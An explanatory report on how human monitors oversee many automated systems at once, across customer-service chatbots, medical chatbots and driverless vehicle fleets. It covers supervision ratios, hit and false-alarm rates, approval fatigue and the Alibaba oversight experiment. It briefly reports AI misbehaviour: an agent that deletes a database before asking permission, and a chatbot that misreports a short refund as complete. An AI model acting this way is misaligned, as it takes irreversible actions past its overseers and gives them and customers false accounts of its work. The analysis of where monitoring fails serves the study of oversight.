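# Human monitors overseeing many automated systems: workload, accuracy and liability

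## What does it mean for one person to oversee many automated systems?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Organisations increasingly ask one person to do this for many systems at once, such as customer-service chatbots, driverless cars, software agents, or automated decisions about loans and benefits. A person assigned to oversee a system may still be unable to catch its failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight".

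In a contact centre, one supervisor may watch a screen of live conversations between customers and chatbots. Cresta, a company that sells such screens, puts the number at dozens and sometimes hundreds at once, and its designers compare the job to facing a wall of televisions on different channels. The software alerts the supervisor to payment disputes, emotional exchanges and possible breaches of the rules, according to Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center*, and the supervisor decides whether and how to step in. But if a chatbot promises a refund that the company's policy does not allow, the conversation may look like all the others, because the customer is pleased and there is no dispute yet. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would have to open that conversation, read it, know the refund policy and act before the customer relies on the promise.

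A monitor is a person whose job is to watch automated systems and step in when they fail. Call centres use the term "supervisor", and Exotel's telephone-software documentation, *Monitored Bots*, uses "monitoring agent". The developer is the organisation that builds the automated system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, which for a customer-service chatbot is the business whose customers are chatting. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools. A chatbot mainly replies, whereas an agent, as Passi and Singh explain in *The Oversight Fallacy*, turns a goal into a plan and acts on it by running code, editing documents or navigating websites. (Call centres also call their human staff agents.) The monitor of an AI agent is often its user, who wants the task finished but is also supposed to check it.

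Escalation is the passing of a case from the automated system to a person. The system can start it, as when a driverless car sends a request for advice. A warning algorithm can also start it, such as the software described in Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview*, which follows a chatbot's conversations and flags the high-risk ones. Or the monitor may notice something and step in unprompted. Someone has to decide in advance which cases should go to a person, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this escalation policy as a trade-off between the time and monitor attention that each interruption takes and the risk of an irreversible error when the system proceeds alone.

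### Four arrangements, and what happens if the monitor does nothing

Writers usually classify oversight by where the human stands in relation to "the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard meanings. A person in the loop takes an active part in the process, a person on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, and with the person out of the loop the system runs without direct intervention. These labels don't specify what happens when the monitor does nothing. That matters more for someone overseeing a hundred machines than for someone overseeing one, because at any moment they are doing nothing about nearly all of them.

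When a person must approve every action, the system waits for each decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how this works for AI agents. The software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, gives the example of hospital chatbots whose answers to patients need one operator's approval before they appear in the chat. If the operator does nothing, no unreviewed answer goes out, but the delay can also do harm. When many systems send requests to the same person, the queue grows, and the quickest way to shorten it is to press "approve". Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. One remedy is to ask less often. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026)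 suggests that a step that only reads data may need no interruption, while a step that changes something may need confirmation first.

With a time window, the system announces an action, waits for a fixed period and goes ahead unless the monitor stops it. If a company's refunds go out after sixty seconds, for example, the record of a refund looks the same whether the monitor judged it sound or was busy with another screen. If ten windows open every minute, a monitor who treats them equally has only six seconds for each, even though the design documents specify sixty. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "trivial monitoring" for set-ups in which the person can halt the machine but cannot otherwise influence its work, which covers a bare yes-or-no approval as well as a time window. They expect monitors in such set-ups to be especially prone to fatigue, to a lack of courage to press stop, and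 to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

Where the monitor intervenes only on escalation, the designers expect the monitor to do nothing most of the time. Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a company statement of February 2026, describes this arrangement for its driverless taxis. Remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice. If nobody responds to a request, the result depends on the fallback that the developer built. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that in this situation the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Such a fallback does not help when the system sends no request and carries on. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still not hand over,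 particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for doing so. A system that is wrong without registering any uncertainty is an even harder case, and the chatbot with its generous refund is an example.

In the last arrangement, a person checks samples afterwards. The Mack Institute describes chatbots that answer customers on their own authority while managers audit the finished chats from time to time. Every answer has taken effect by then, so if the monitor does nothing, existing faults can recur. The chance that a sample catches a fault depends on how often the fault occurs. Richpanel, a vendor of customer-support software, offers as a planning convention that most contact centres check a low single-digit percentage of conversations by hand. If reviewers check a random 2 per cent, they see a fault that occurs in *n* conversations at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 2 per cent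 for one conversation, about 18 per cent for ten and about 87 per cent for a hundred. Sampling is therefore a decent way to discover a recurring fault, such as a faulty refund rule, but it does little to protect the first customers affected.

Deployers can combine these arrangements, for example by requiring approval for large payments and checking only a sample of routine questions. The arrangement in operation may differ from the one on paper. If an AI agent deletes a database and then displays a request for permission, the monitor is reviewing the deletion afterwards, not approving it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this kind of exchange "notification rather than control".

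### What a supervision ratio counts

The supervision ratio is the number of automated systems per monitor on duty. It is an ambiguous measure of workload because "number of systems" can mean the systems an organisation owns, those currently running, those somebody is watching, or those with a pending request for help. These four numbers can differ greatly.

Waymo's figures show how much the ratio of vehicles to people depends on which vehicles are counted. In its February statement, Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per person. (Remote assistance is advice given from a distance to a vehicle that goes on driving itself.) But not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo also reported more than four million miles of driving a week, or roughly 24,000 in an average hour. If a moving car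 averages 20 miles an hour (an assumption, not a Waymo figure), about 1,200 cars are moving at a time and the ratio drops to 17. If only vehicles under continuous watch are counted, the ratio is zero. The number of requests would show how hard the 70 people work, but outsiders do not have it. Seven companies replied to Markey's questions about remote assistance, and according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none disclosed how often its staff intervene.

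A ratio of 43 systems to one person could mean an easy shift or an impossible one, depending on how long each system can run alone, how long each intervention takes, and utilisation, the share of the monitor's working time that interventions fill. An estimate called fan-out combines the first two factors.

Ratios also change as sources repeat them. One popular figure is 50 to 100 AI agents per human supervisor. Statisfy's *The AI CSM Pod Model*, a vendor's blog post, traces it to the consultancy McKinsey, which had described a team of two to five people for 50 to 100 agents, or between 10 and 50 agents per person.

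Even within call centres, the numbers are hard to compare. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a product that lets one supervisor oversee up to four live calls, guide the AI privately, take over mid-call and hand the call back. A person can plausibly keep some track of four calls. A Cresta screen shows hundreds of conversations, but nobody can read a hundred chats at once, so that figure mostly counts conversations that are available to be watched. Richpanel gives a convention of one team lead per eight to ten human employees, but there seems to be no equivalent rule for AI agents with evidence behind it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that existing examples do not establish when a person should step in, especially where operators supervise many agents at once.

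### Hit rate and false alarm rate

A ratio describes how an organisation has assigned its people. Whether those people catch failures is a separate measurement, and it takes two figures. The hit rate is the share of real failures that a monitor catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the monitor wrongly flags. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 20 are wrong:

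| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers | 15 | 5 | Hit rate: 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| 980 sound answers | 49 | 931 | False alarm rate: 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |

Neither figure means much alone, because a monitor can get a perfect hit rate by uselessly flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything and catching no failures. The monitor who approves everything is still right about 98 per cent of the answers, because 980 of them were sound, while the more careful monitor in the table is right about only 94.6 per cent. When failures are rare, a person who has stopped looking can therefore score higher on overall accuracy than one who checks carefully, and a log showing that a human signed off every case proves very little.

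The same arithmetic applies to warning algorithms. An algorithm with the rates in the table would raise 64 alerts, and fewer than one in four (15) would concern real failures. When an algorithm decides which cases the monitor sees, the share of failures caught is the algorithm's hit rate multiplied by the monitor's. If the algorithm escalates 80 per cent of failures and the monitor recognises 75 per cent of those, together they catch 60 per cent. Even a monitor who recognised every escalated failure would miss the 20 per cent that the algorithm did not escalate.

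### Why organisations want high ratios, and why they keep a person

The most obvious motive for having one person oversee many systems is to reduce labour costs. Exotel tells prospective buyers that a bot with a small monitoring team reduces the need for a large queue of human staff and lowers the cost of each interaction. The saving is greater when a service runs around the clock. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, four days one week and three the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. At that rate, keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes four people, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with this schedule therefore saves four salaries if it can remove one seat by assigning more systems to each person.

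Some executives argue that volume leaves them no choice. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, said of AI agents that deal directly with other AI agents, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops" at a conference in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can impose significant costs on deployers and undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work by itself. A company that paid a person to check every step would indeed save little by using the agent. But neither the cost of oversight nor the shortage of people changes the hit rate.

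Human oversight, however, is one of the central requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The firm notes that data protection law has long treated human intervention as a safeguard in automated decisions about individuals. In a May 2026 checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. In the United States, Senator Markey's office argues that a self-driving vehicle with nobody at the wheel needs far more rigorous remote-assistance safeguards than one with a human backup.

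The evidence here on what customers want is indirect and comes from companies with something to sell. Foroudian reports that Sanas aims its four-call product at health care, banking and telecoms, where mistakes are expensive. Google Cloud tells businesses that human oversight will let them launch chatbots sooner and rescue conversations before frustrated customers leave. It also says supervisors can spot sales opportunities and transfer those customers to a sales agent. One supervisor may therefore be watching for errors, frustrated customers and possible sales at the same time.

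A deployer can satisfy both pressures cheaply by keeping a person on duty and assigning that person more systems. DLA Piper observes that a governance document may say a person remains "in the loop" while the actual workflow leaves that person little time. Passi and Singh warn that the monitor may also become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a human operator who is blamed for a system the operator barely controlled.

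## How are people assigned to supervise automated chats, and with what results?

In automated customer service, software can route a customer to an AI while a warning algorithm follows the chat. If the algorithm raises an alert, the chat goes to a monitor, and a person can take over from the AI and finish it. Companies hope that most chats will end without an alert. Monitors therefore see only some of the AI's mistakes, and which ones they see depends largely on how other people configured the software.

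### From routing to completion

Routing limits the kinds of mistakes that can occur. Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, sends only standardised problems to the AI and the rest to human workers (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). In August 2024, fewer than one in ten chats qualified for the AI.

The warning algorithm then searches the conversation for signs of trouble. Google Cloud's *User guide* describes two methods, sentiment analysis and a feature called "AI coach". Deployers can use either or both, and they write the rules that trigger an alert. Alibaba runs one algorithm that looks for frustration and another that looks for changes in what the customer wants, since a customer who begins with a simple payment question may move on to something the AI can't handle. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software,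 released a different design in spring 2025. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* explains that the deployer gives the AI written instructions on when to raise a flag, such as when a customer requests a refund or sounds frustrated. The AI is reporting on its own conversation, so if it has misunderstood the customer, it may also misjudge whether to raise the flag.

Google Cloud suggests testing the set-up by phoning the chatbot, expressing negative sentiments and checking that the call appears on the supervisor's dashboard. This tests whether an unhappy caller triggers an alert, but not whether a mistaken refund would.

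Products differ in how they alert monitors, which affects what a monitor can catch. Google Cloud's tool displays only flagged conversations, so the monitor can't notice what the algorithm missed. Salesforce's screen lists every active chat and lets the monitor open any transcript, but a monitor with a hundred chats still needs some basis for choosing which to open. Google's software also assigns calls to available supervisors in rotation. This evens out the number of calls, but one supervisor may still get three hard ones in a row.

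With both products, the monitor's main tool is a button that transfers the customer to another human employee. UnofficialSF gives the example of a traveller annoyed that a fare includes no checked baggage. The supervisor sees that the AI can sell the traveller the baggage without help, and leaves the chat alone. On Taobao, by contrast, a monitor who takes over a chat also finishes it. This affects how many chats one monitor can supervise, because a monitor who transfers a chat can be back at the screen within seconds if a colleague is free, while one who finishes it may be busy for several minutes as other AI chats carry on.

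In a survey by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025, *Customer Service Operations*), customers preferred a transfer in which the first agent passes on the context, even if they had to wait longer. The researchers note that chatbots typically can't pass on context, and that customers often have to start again.

In one Taobao transcript, a customer who had paid 653 received a refund of 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The customer kept asking where the money was, and a worker took over. The worker found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the difference. Correcting the mistake required access to the order, knowledge of how fees work and the authority to refund one. A monitor without these could have noticed the mistake but not corrected it.

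### How many chats for one monitor?

*Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025), the Mack Institute paper behind the hospital examples above, describes six ways of dividing the work between people and chatbots. In two of them, people answer the customers and an AI audits the answers, either live or afterwards. In two more, the AI either offers a person several options to choose from or drafts one answer for the person to edit and send. In the last two, the chatbot answers and a person audits it, either live or afterwards.

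Only live auditing by a person raises the question of how many chats one monitor can follow. Meincke and Terwiesch reason that live auditing cuts the human time per chat so sharply that one operator can oversee several chatbots in parallel. They do not say how many, and call determining the number "the challenge". They write that, ideally, the chatbot would call for help when it is uncertain, or a second chatbot would watch the first and alert the operator.

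They give more definite advice on introducing such a system. A company could start with people answering every request, then test the chatbot on the situations those people met to estimate how reliably it handles them. They suggest that people keep answering high-risk requests, and they consider the two audited arrangements suitable for large numbers of simple requests. A company that followed this advice would at least know roughly how often its chatbot fails before deciding how many chats to give each monitor.

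*Human in the Loop, Not Out of the Loop* (Sharma, 2026), a marketing article for the vendor Exotel, claims that one person can effectively oversee "dozens" of AI conversations at once. Each chat has a traffic-light status. It is green while the customer's mood is neutral or good and the software detects no risk, orange when the mood dips, the AI's confidence falls or the topic becomes sensitive, and red when someone should step in. Sharma cites no trial or measurement for the figure. The claim also assumes that green chats need no attention, but Sharma lists confident, factually wrong answers among the dangers of AI, and such an answer could leave both the customer's mood and the AI's confidence high.

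Elsewhere in the article, Sharma more cautiously recommends that staff start by watching every exchange, then watch only flagged or high-risk chats once the company has evidence that the AI performs adequately. The figure of "dozens" applies to that later stage.

### The operators behind Brenda

*Becoming a chatbot* (Preston, 2022) describes Laura Preston's nine months, beginning in 2019, as one of about sixty operators behind Brenda, a chatbot that answered text messages about flats to rent at thousands of properties in the United States. Operators watched over Brenda around the clock and were paid $25 an hour. The company wanted customers to believe they were texting a person, and most of the operators were poets and other writers.

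Brenda scanned each message for keywords and gave it a label. The word "dog", for example, might produce the pet policy label and a standard text about pet deposits. Once the reply was ready, the operator had three minutes to correct the label or edit the text. After that, the reply went to the customer, whether or not anyone had read it. Messages that Brenda could not classify got their own label and went to the operator to answer in Brenda's style.

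Preston does not give the number of conversations per operator, but some of the figures allow a staffing estimate. Operators worked fifteen to thirty hours a week, so sixty of them could keep five to eleven people on duty at any time. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 properties, each person on duty covered at least 180. But the workload depended on the messages, which often arrived several at once, with a ping that operators could not mute. Operators had to work out which timers were closest to zero and start with those. A normal shift lasted five hours with one ten-minute break, and many operators worked double shifts.

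A senior operator watched the inbox statistics, and anyone who left a message unanswered for more than a few minutes could expect to be criticized publicly on the team's Slack channel. Management could therefore see delays immediately, but poor replies sent on time were much harder to spot.

Over the months Preston became fast enough to clear the inbox with little mental effort, picking out words like "pets" and "rent" without reading the sentences around them. Preston stopped worrying about tone and let through any message that was factually accurate. This also reduced Preston's workload, because customers confided less in Brenda when she sounded odd, so fewer messages needed an operator's answer. The decline resembles approval fatigue, except that by this account Preston still checked the facts. An auditor who counted only factual errors might have found nothing wrong, despite the many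 unhelpful replies.

Operators could not have fixed all of Brenda's failures even if they noticed them immediately, because they had never seen the properties and the rules forbade Brenda to say "I don't know". When a disabled customer asked whether a flat was on the ground floor, the approved reply was to suggest a visit. Existing tenants sent photographs of mould and collapsed ceilings because they had no other number to write to, and Preston could only recommend the maintenance line.

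This account is one writer's memoir, without error counts, and Brenda's keyword matching was primitive by current standards. But the time pressure came from a three-minute timer and a supervisor who tracked delays, and a company could just as easily use both with a modern language model.

### The Alibaba experiment

Wang and colleagues compared customer-service workers who supervised an AI with workers who did not. Alibaba ran the experiment on Taobao in August 2024, and the results appeared in May 2026. It covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. All of the workers worked without the AI for the first two weeks of the month. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI in the chats it could take and handled their other chats themselves, while the remaining 345 handled all their chats themselves. The researchers then compared how each group's results changed between the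 two periods, to account for differences that existed beforehand.

The workers were remote gig workers paid per chat. For chats the AI could not take, Alibaba multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For chats the AI could take, pay depended on the number of chats, whether the AI or a person handled them.

In the chats the AI could take, average duration fell by 16.8 per cent and customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not change clearly, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. In the chats left to humans, duration fell by 1.8 per cent and ratings rose by 0.091 points. Across all chats, service became 3.2 per cent faster with no significant change in either measure of quality. Only about one chat in six received a rating,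 so the ratings describe only the customers who chose to respond.

The AI saved time but left the small group of customers it served worse off. A manager who looked only at the overall figures would miss this harm.

To find out when supervision helped, Wang and colleagues sorted the AI's chats by what happened in them. Technical escalations were chats where the algorithm detected a request beyond the AI's abilities, and emotional escalations were those where it detected frustration or doubt in the customer. In other chats the worker stepped in before any alert, and in about a third nobody stepped in. The researchers compared each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

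| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
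| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | no clear change | −0.858 |

The table has two columns for duration because the researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages. This is accurate for small changes and misleading for large ones. Chats without escalation took about half as long as their human-handled counterparts, not about a third as long. (The 16.8 per cent above becomes 15.5.)

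Supervision worked well for technical escalations. The chats took longer, but customers rated them about the same as chats that a person handled throughout. Supervision worked badly for emotional escalations, where more customers contacted support again and ratings dropped by almost a full point.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by timing and effort. Emotional escalations tended to happen late in the chat, after the customer's irritation had built up, while technical escalations and those that workers started came much earlier. Workers also did less after an emotional escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, against about ten in the other two groups, and took the initiative in 44 per cent of the chats, against 57 per cent. They offered weaker solutions and sought less information, though they expressed about as much empathy. The researchers suggest that the workers saw little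 hope of rescuing the chat and held back their effort, which they connect with learned helplessness.

The evidence on timing is only descriptive, and some of the evidence on effort is weaker than it looks. Workers contributed 43 per cent of the exchanges in emotionally escalated chats, against 65 per cent in technical ones, but their share is bound to be smaller if the AI has talked for longer before they take over. After the takeover, they took part in 5.1 exchanges in emotional chats, only slightly fewer than the roughly 5.4 in technical ones. The figures on initiative and solutions are more persuasive, because they concern only what the worker wrote after taking over. A language model scored these messages, and its scores agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 500 chats. Pay may also have lowered effort, since workers earned no more for handling a chat carefully than for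 handling it carelessly. But they were paid the same way for technical escalations, where they tried harder, so pay alone does not explain the gap.

The comparisons by type of escalation are also not randomized, since Alibaba randomly assigned only the workers. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on twelve variables, including the topic, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance, but these describe how a chat began. In an emotional escalation, the customer by definition became frustrated or suspicious later, and many of the matched customers presumably never did. Some of the 0.928-point gap may therefore arise because angry customers give low ratings whoever serves them. Similarly, workers who stepped in first may appear to do better because they chose chats that were easier to save.

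This kind of selection makes the result for chats without escalation more striking. These should have been the AI's successes, since neither the algorithm nor the worker had stepped in, but ratings still fell by 0.858 points. If each group's change in ratings is weighted by its share of the chats, roughly two thirds of the total fall comes from chats that no person took over. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication, because these customers did not come back more often than others. If that is right, the monitors missed no substantive errors, but they left alone many conversations that customers disliked. A warning algorithm that looks for unsolved problems would not have flagged those conversations either.

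The experiment does not show how many chats a monitor can supervise, because Alibaba did not vary the number. Workers had on average 3.14 chats open at once, counting both AI chats and those they handled themselves, and this did not change when the AI was introduced. Few of these were AI chats. The 302 workers supervised 11,507 AI chats in 17 days, or about 38 each. That is two or three of the roughly 45 chats a worker had per working day. Even with so few to supervise, workers noticed problems before the algorithm did in only a minority of cases, and they started 18 per cent of the takeovers.

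Human monitors took over about two thirds of the chats handled by Alibaba's AI. At that rate, a monitor with 24 chats would have to take over 16. The AI dates from 2024, and a current system would probably need less help. Still, a vendor's claim that one person can monitor "dozens" of chats means little unless the vendor also discloses how often that person has to step in.

The improvement in the chats left to humans should also be interpreted with some caution. Wang and colleagues found that workers who supervised the AI switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. They conclude that the AI freed some of the workers' attention, which is plausible, but it took over only a few chats per worker each day. The quality bonus may have helped by giving workers a reason to spend any spare attention on these chats in particular.

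The researchers ask whether companies should employ specialised supervisors. People who only watched AI chats might notice frustration sooner and intervene more willingly. But they would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed, and could gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems. Workers who supervise AI chats and also serve customers themselves keep their skills but may step in too late. Alibaba tested only this mixed role, so the benefits of specialisation are still conjecture. The company extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

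### Doctors who supervise medical chatbots

Researchers have published more detail on how supervision works in medicine, where the stakes are higher. The strictest arrangement gives each chat its own doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE before an appointment, and a doctor watched the patient's screen over a video call throughout each chat. The seven doctors who shared this work were trained to stop a chat if someone was in danger, if the AI was causing serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it.

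No doctor stopped a chat. Doctors made three remarks to patients, one to check for an emergency that turned out not to exist, one to clarify when to seek emergency care, and one to correct the AI when it treated a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the doctor talked to the patient and could correct other errors.

Zero stops in 100 chats is reassuring but limited evidence. If three chats in every hundred needed stopping, a run of 100 without one would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. The number also doesn't measure the doctors' hit rate, since a doctor who overlooked a danger would also record no stop. Brodeur and colleagues later had the transcripts graded by doctors who had not supervised the chats they graded. These doctors found few faults, mostly gaps in the patient's medical or family history, but they were judging the quality of the conversation, not the supervisor's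 vigilance.

The clinic also kept difficult cases away from AMIE by excluding emergencies, pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. Two ineligible patients got through this screening because they booked for one reason and revealed only during the chat that they wanted to discuss another.

The supervising doctors said they mostly observed. Because each doctor watched one chat at a time, the arrangement saves no medical labour during the chat, and a clinic that wanted to save any would have to watch less closely.

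At Alan, a French health and insurance company, doctors supervise Mo, a chatbot that answers medical questions in the company's app (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, *Conversational Medical AI*, 2024). Mo's messages go straight to the patient, and a general practitioner must rate each one within 15 minutes. The doctor can stop Mo at any time or hide a message, but must take over the chat after hiding one. When the chat ends, the doctor reviews all of it and contacts the patient. As on Taobao, much of the protection comes from limiting which conversations the chatbot handles. During the three-week study in autumn 2024, Mo set aside 41 per cent of conversations because they concerned insurance or administration or because the patient showed signs of mental distress.

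Of Mo's 1,265 messages, the doctors rated 45 as poor and hid three. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, although they found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. Lizée and colleagues, most of whom work for Alan, conclude that oversight ensured safety. However, the same doctors supervised and rated the messages, so an error that a doctor failed to recognise would count as a good message.

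The 15-minute limit is also long compared with the chats. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation. At that pace, a conversation could end in five or six minutes, well before the deadline for checking its first message. The doctors may usually have been much quicker than the rule required, but the rule guarantees only that a doctor will see bad advice soon after the patient does. A correction ten minutes later is probably good enough for most medical questions, but not for a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance.

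Lizée and colleagues do not report how many chats each doctor supervised at once. Patients began only 340 chats with Mo in 21 days. Mo was available for 14 hours a day, so it averaged just over one new chat an hour across the whole service. The doctors also answered other patients during this time, but the results don't show how they would have managed with ten or twenty of Mo's chats open.

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is the first mental-health chatbot using generative AI to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Brodeur and colleagues report that staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate answer or when they saw an immediate safety concern. The company Hippocratic AI gives its AI agents only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and has them hand over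 to nurses when necessary.

Another design removes the need to watch chats live. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that interviewed patients but withheld individual medical advice until a doctor authorised it. In simulated consultations, it was compared with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction. The supervising doctors strongly preferred the AI's consultations, but this reflects the quality of the work they received and doesn't show how many errors they caught. As with the hospital chatbots that need an operator's approval, the patient waits if the doctor is busy. Because the doctor reviews finished interviews one after another, the supervision ratio should reflect how many cases arrive in an hour and how long each needs, rather than the number of simultaneous chats.

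## How are people assigned to driverless vehicle fleets?

In driverless fleets, each case goes to someone who is free when it arrives, much as in the version of AMIE that leaves finished interviews for a doctor. These fleets are also the best documented example of one person serving many machines. Seven American companies described their remote staff to Senator Markey in early 2026, California's regulator collects data on cars that get stuck, and federal investigators publish accounts of individual failures. Robotaxi failures are also easier for other people to notice than a chatbot's bad advice, which often only the customer sees, because a failed car may stop in a junction and block a fire engine.

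### Assistance, driving and watching

The word "teleoperation" causes a lot of confusion because its definition varies. Insurance Journal (2025) uses it for any remote human access to a vehicle. Waymo uses it only for remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance, and says its staff never do this. They provide only remote assistance, by answering a query from the car or suggesting a path.

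A safety driver in a test car has a different job, which is to watch one vehicle continuously, as the driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was supposed to do. None of the seven companies describes remote staff who watch each driverless vehicle this way. Zoox comes closest. It told Markey that its staff monitor the robotaxis in its fleet, but that the staff are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request.

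Two companies allow small exceptions. Tesla lets remote staff take direct control of a stationary car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and says nobody has used it outside training.

These distinctions affect how many vehicles one person can serve. Remote driving occupies a person completely, and a delay in the video feed can make it dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research that puts the delay at which remote driving becomes dangerous at about 300 milliseconds. Neither research nor federal standards have set a limit for remote assistance. The companies report typical one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds, but a car can wait far longer for a person to become free.

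### What 43 vehicles per person means

Waymo's agents work from a common pool and are not each assigned a set group of vehicles. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, and then waits for another, which may come from a different city. In February, Waymo counted about 70 agents on duty, or one for every 43 vehicles.

In another respect, the ratio overstates the staffing. Agents may answer only the types of request they are certified for, so the 70 people on duty form several smaller pools. An Event Response Team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. About half of Waymo's agents work there, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. If the people on duty are split the same way, the team has at most 35 of them, or one for at least 86 vehicles.

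Waymo's ride and staffing figures imply an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. The company provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, with 70 agents on duty at a time. That is at most one and three-quarter minutes of staff time per ride. If an answer takes 20 seconds (an assumption, since Waymo says only "seconds"), the agents could answer five requests on every ride. The published figures don't show whether agents are that busy or spend most of the shift waiting, which is why Markey asked how often they step in.

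All seven companies declined to tell him. Waymo calls both the figure and its internal ratios of operators to vehicles trade secrets. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that companies count sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead.

May Mobility has a point, because a raw count of requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Waymo says that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, and that its cars sometimes send requests when they could proceed without help. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem, and the companies could have provided it without revealing how their software works.

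Companies offer some evidence that the need for help is falling. Waymo says that requests per mile have dropped materially, so its staff need not grow as fast as its fleet. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. This shows that the software learned to handle one kind of problem, but the total number of interactions may still have grown.

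Waymo also reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. This strong record suggests that constant human monitoring may be less necessary, but it covers the cars and remote staff together, so it can't show how many mistakes the staff caught or caused. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's training and working practices and confirmed that they followed an industry standard for remote assistance. Waymo doesn't report any figure from the audit for the share of problems that staff caught.

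### Shifts, breaks and pressure to be quick

Four of the letters to Markey give working hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | Rule on fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and further breaks away from the desk | Time off for fatigue, with no retaliation for reporting it |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Managers remove anyone too tired to continue |
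| Tesla | 7½ hours in the seat | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Staff who report fatigue need not continue |
| Waymo | 9 hours in the examples given | Agents can log out when tired | Software passes their tasks to others |

Aurora's shifts look the most demanding, particularly at night, but it is hard to judge them by their hours without knowing the number of requests. A person could be bored by two requests in 12 hours or exhausted by two a minute. May Mobility's fixed breaks let people rest without having to admit they are tired. Waymo's agents have to decide for themselves when to log out, and a conscientious agent may be reluctant to do so when requests are piling up.

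Companies also measure speed. Waymo judges agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional records how long staff take to connect and to resolve a request. Speed matters because a slow answer can leave a car blocking traffic, and it's also much easier to measure than whether the answer was right. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, but it has to discover the mistake first. Like call centres, it audits a sample of events, which can miss rare errors.

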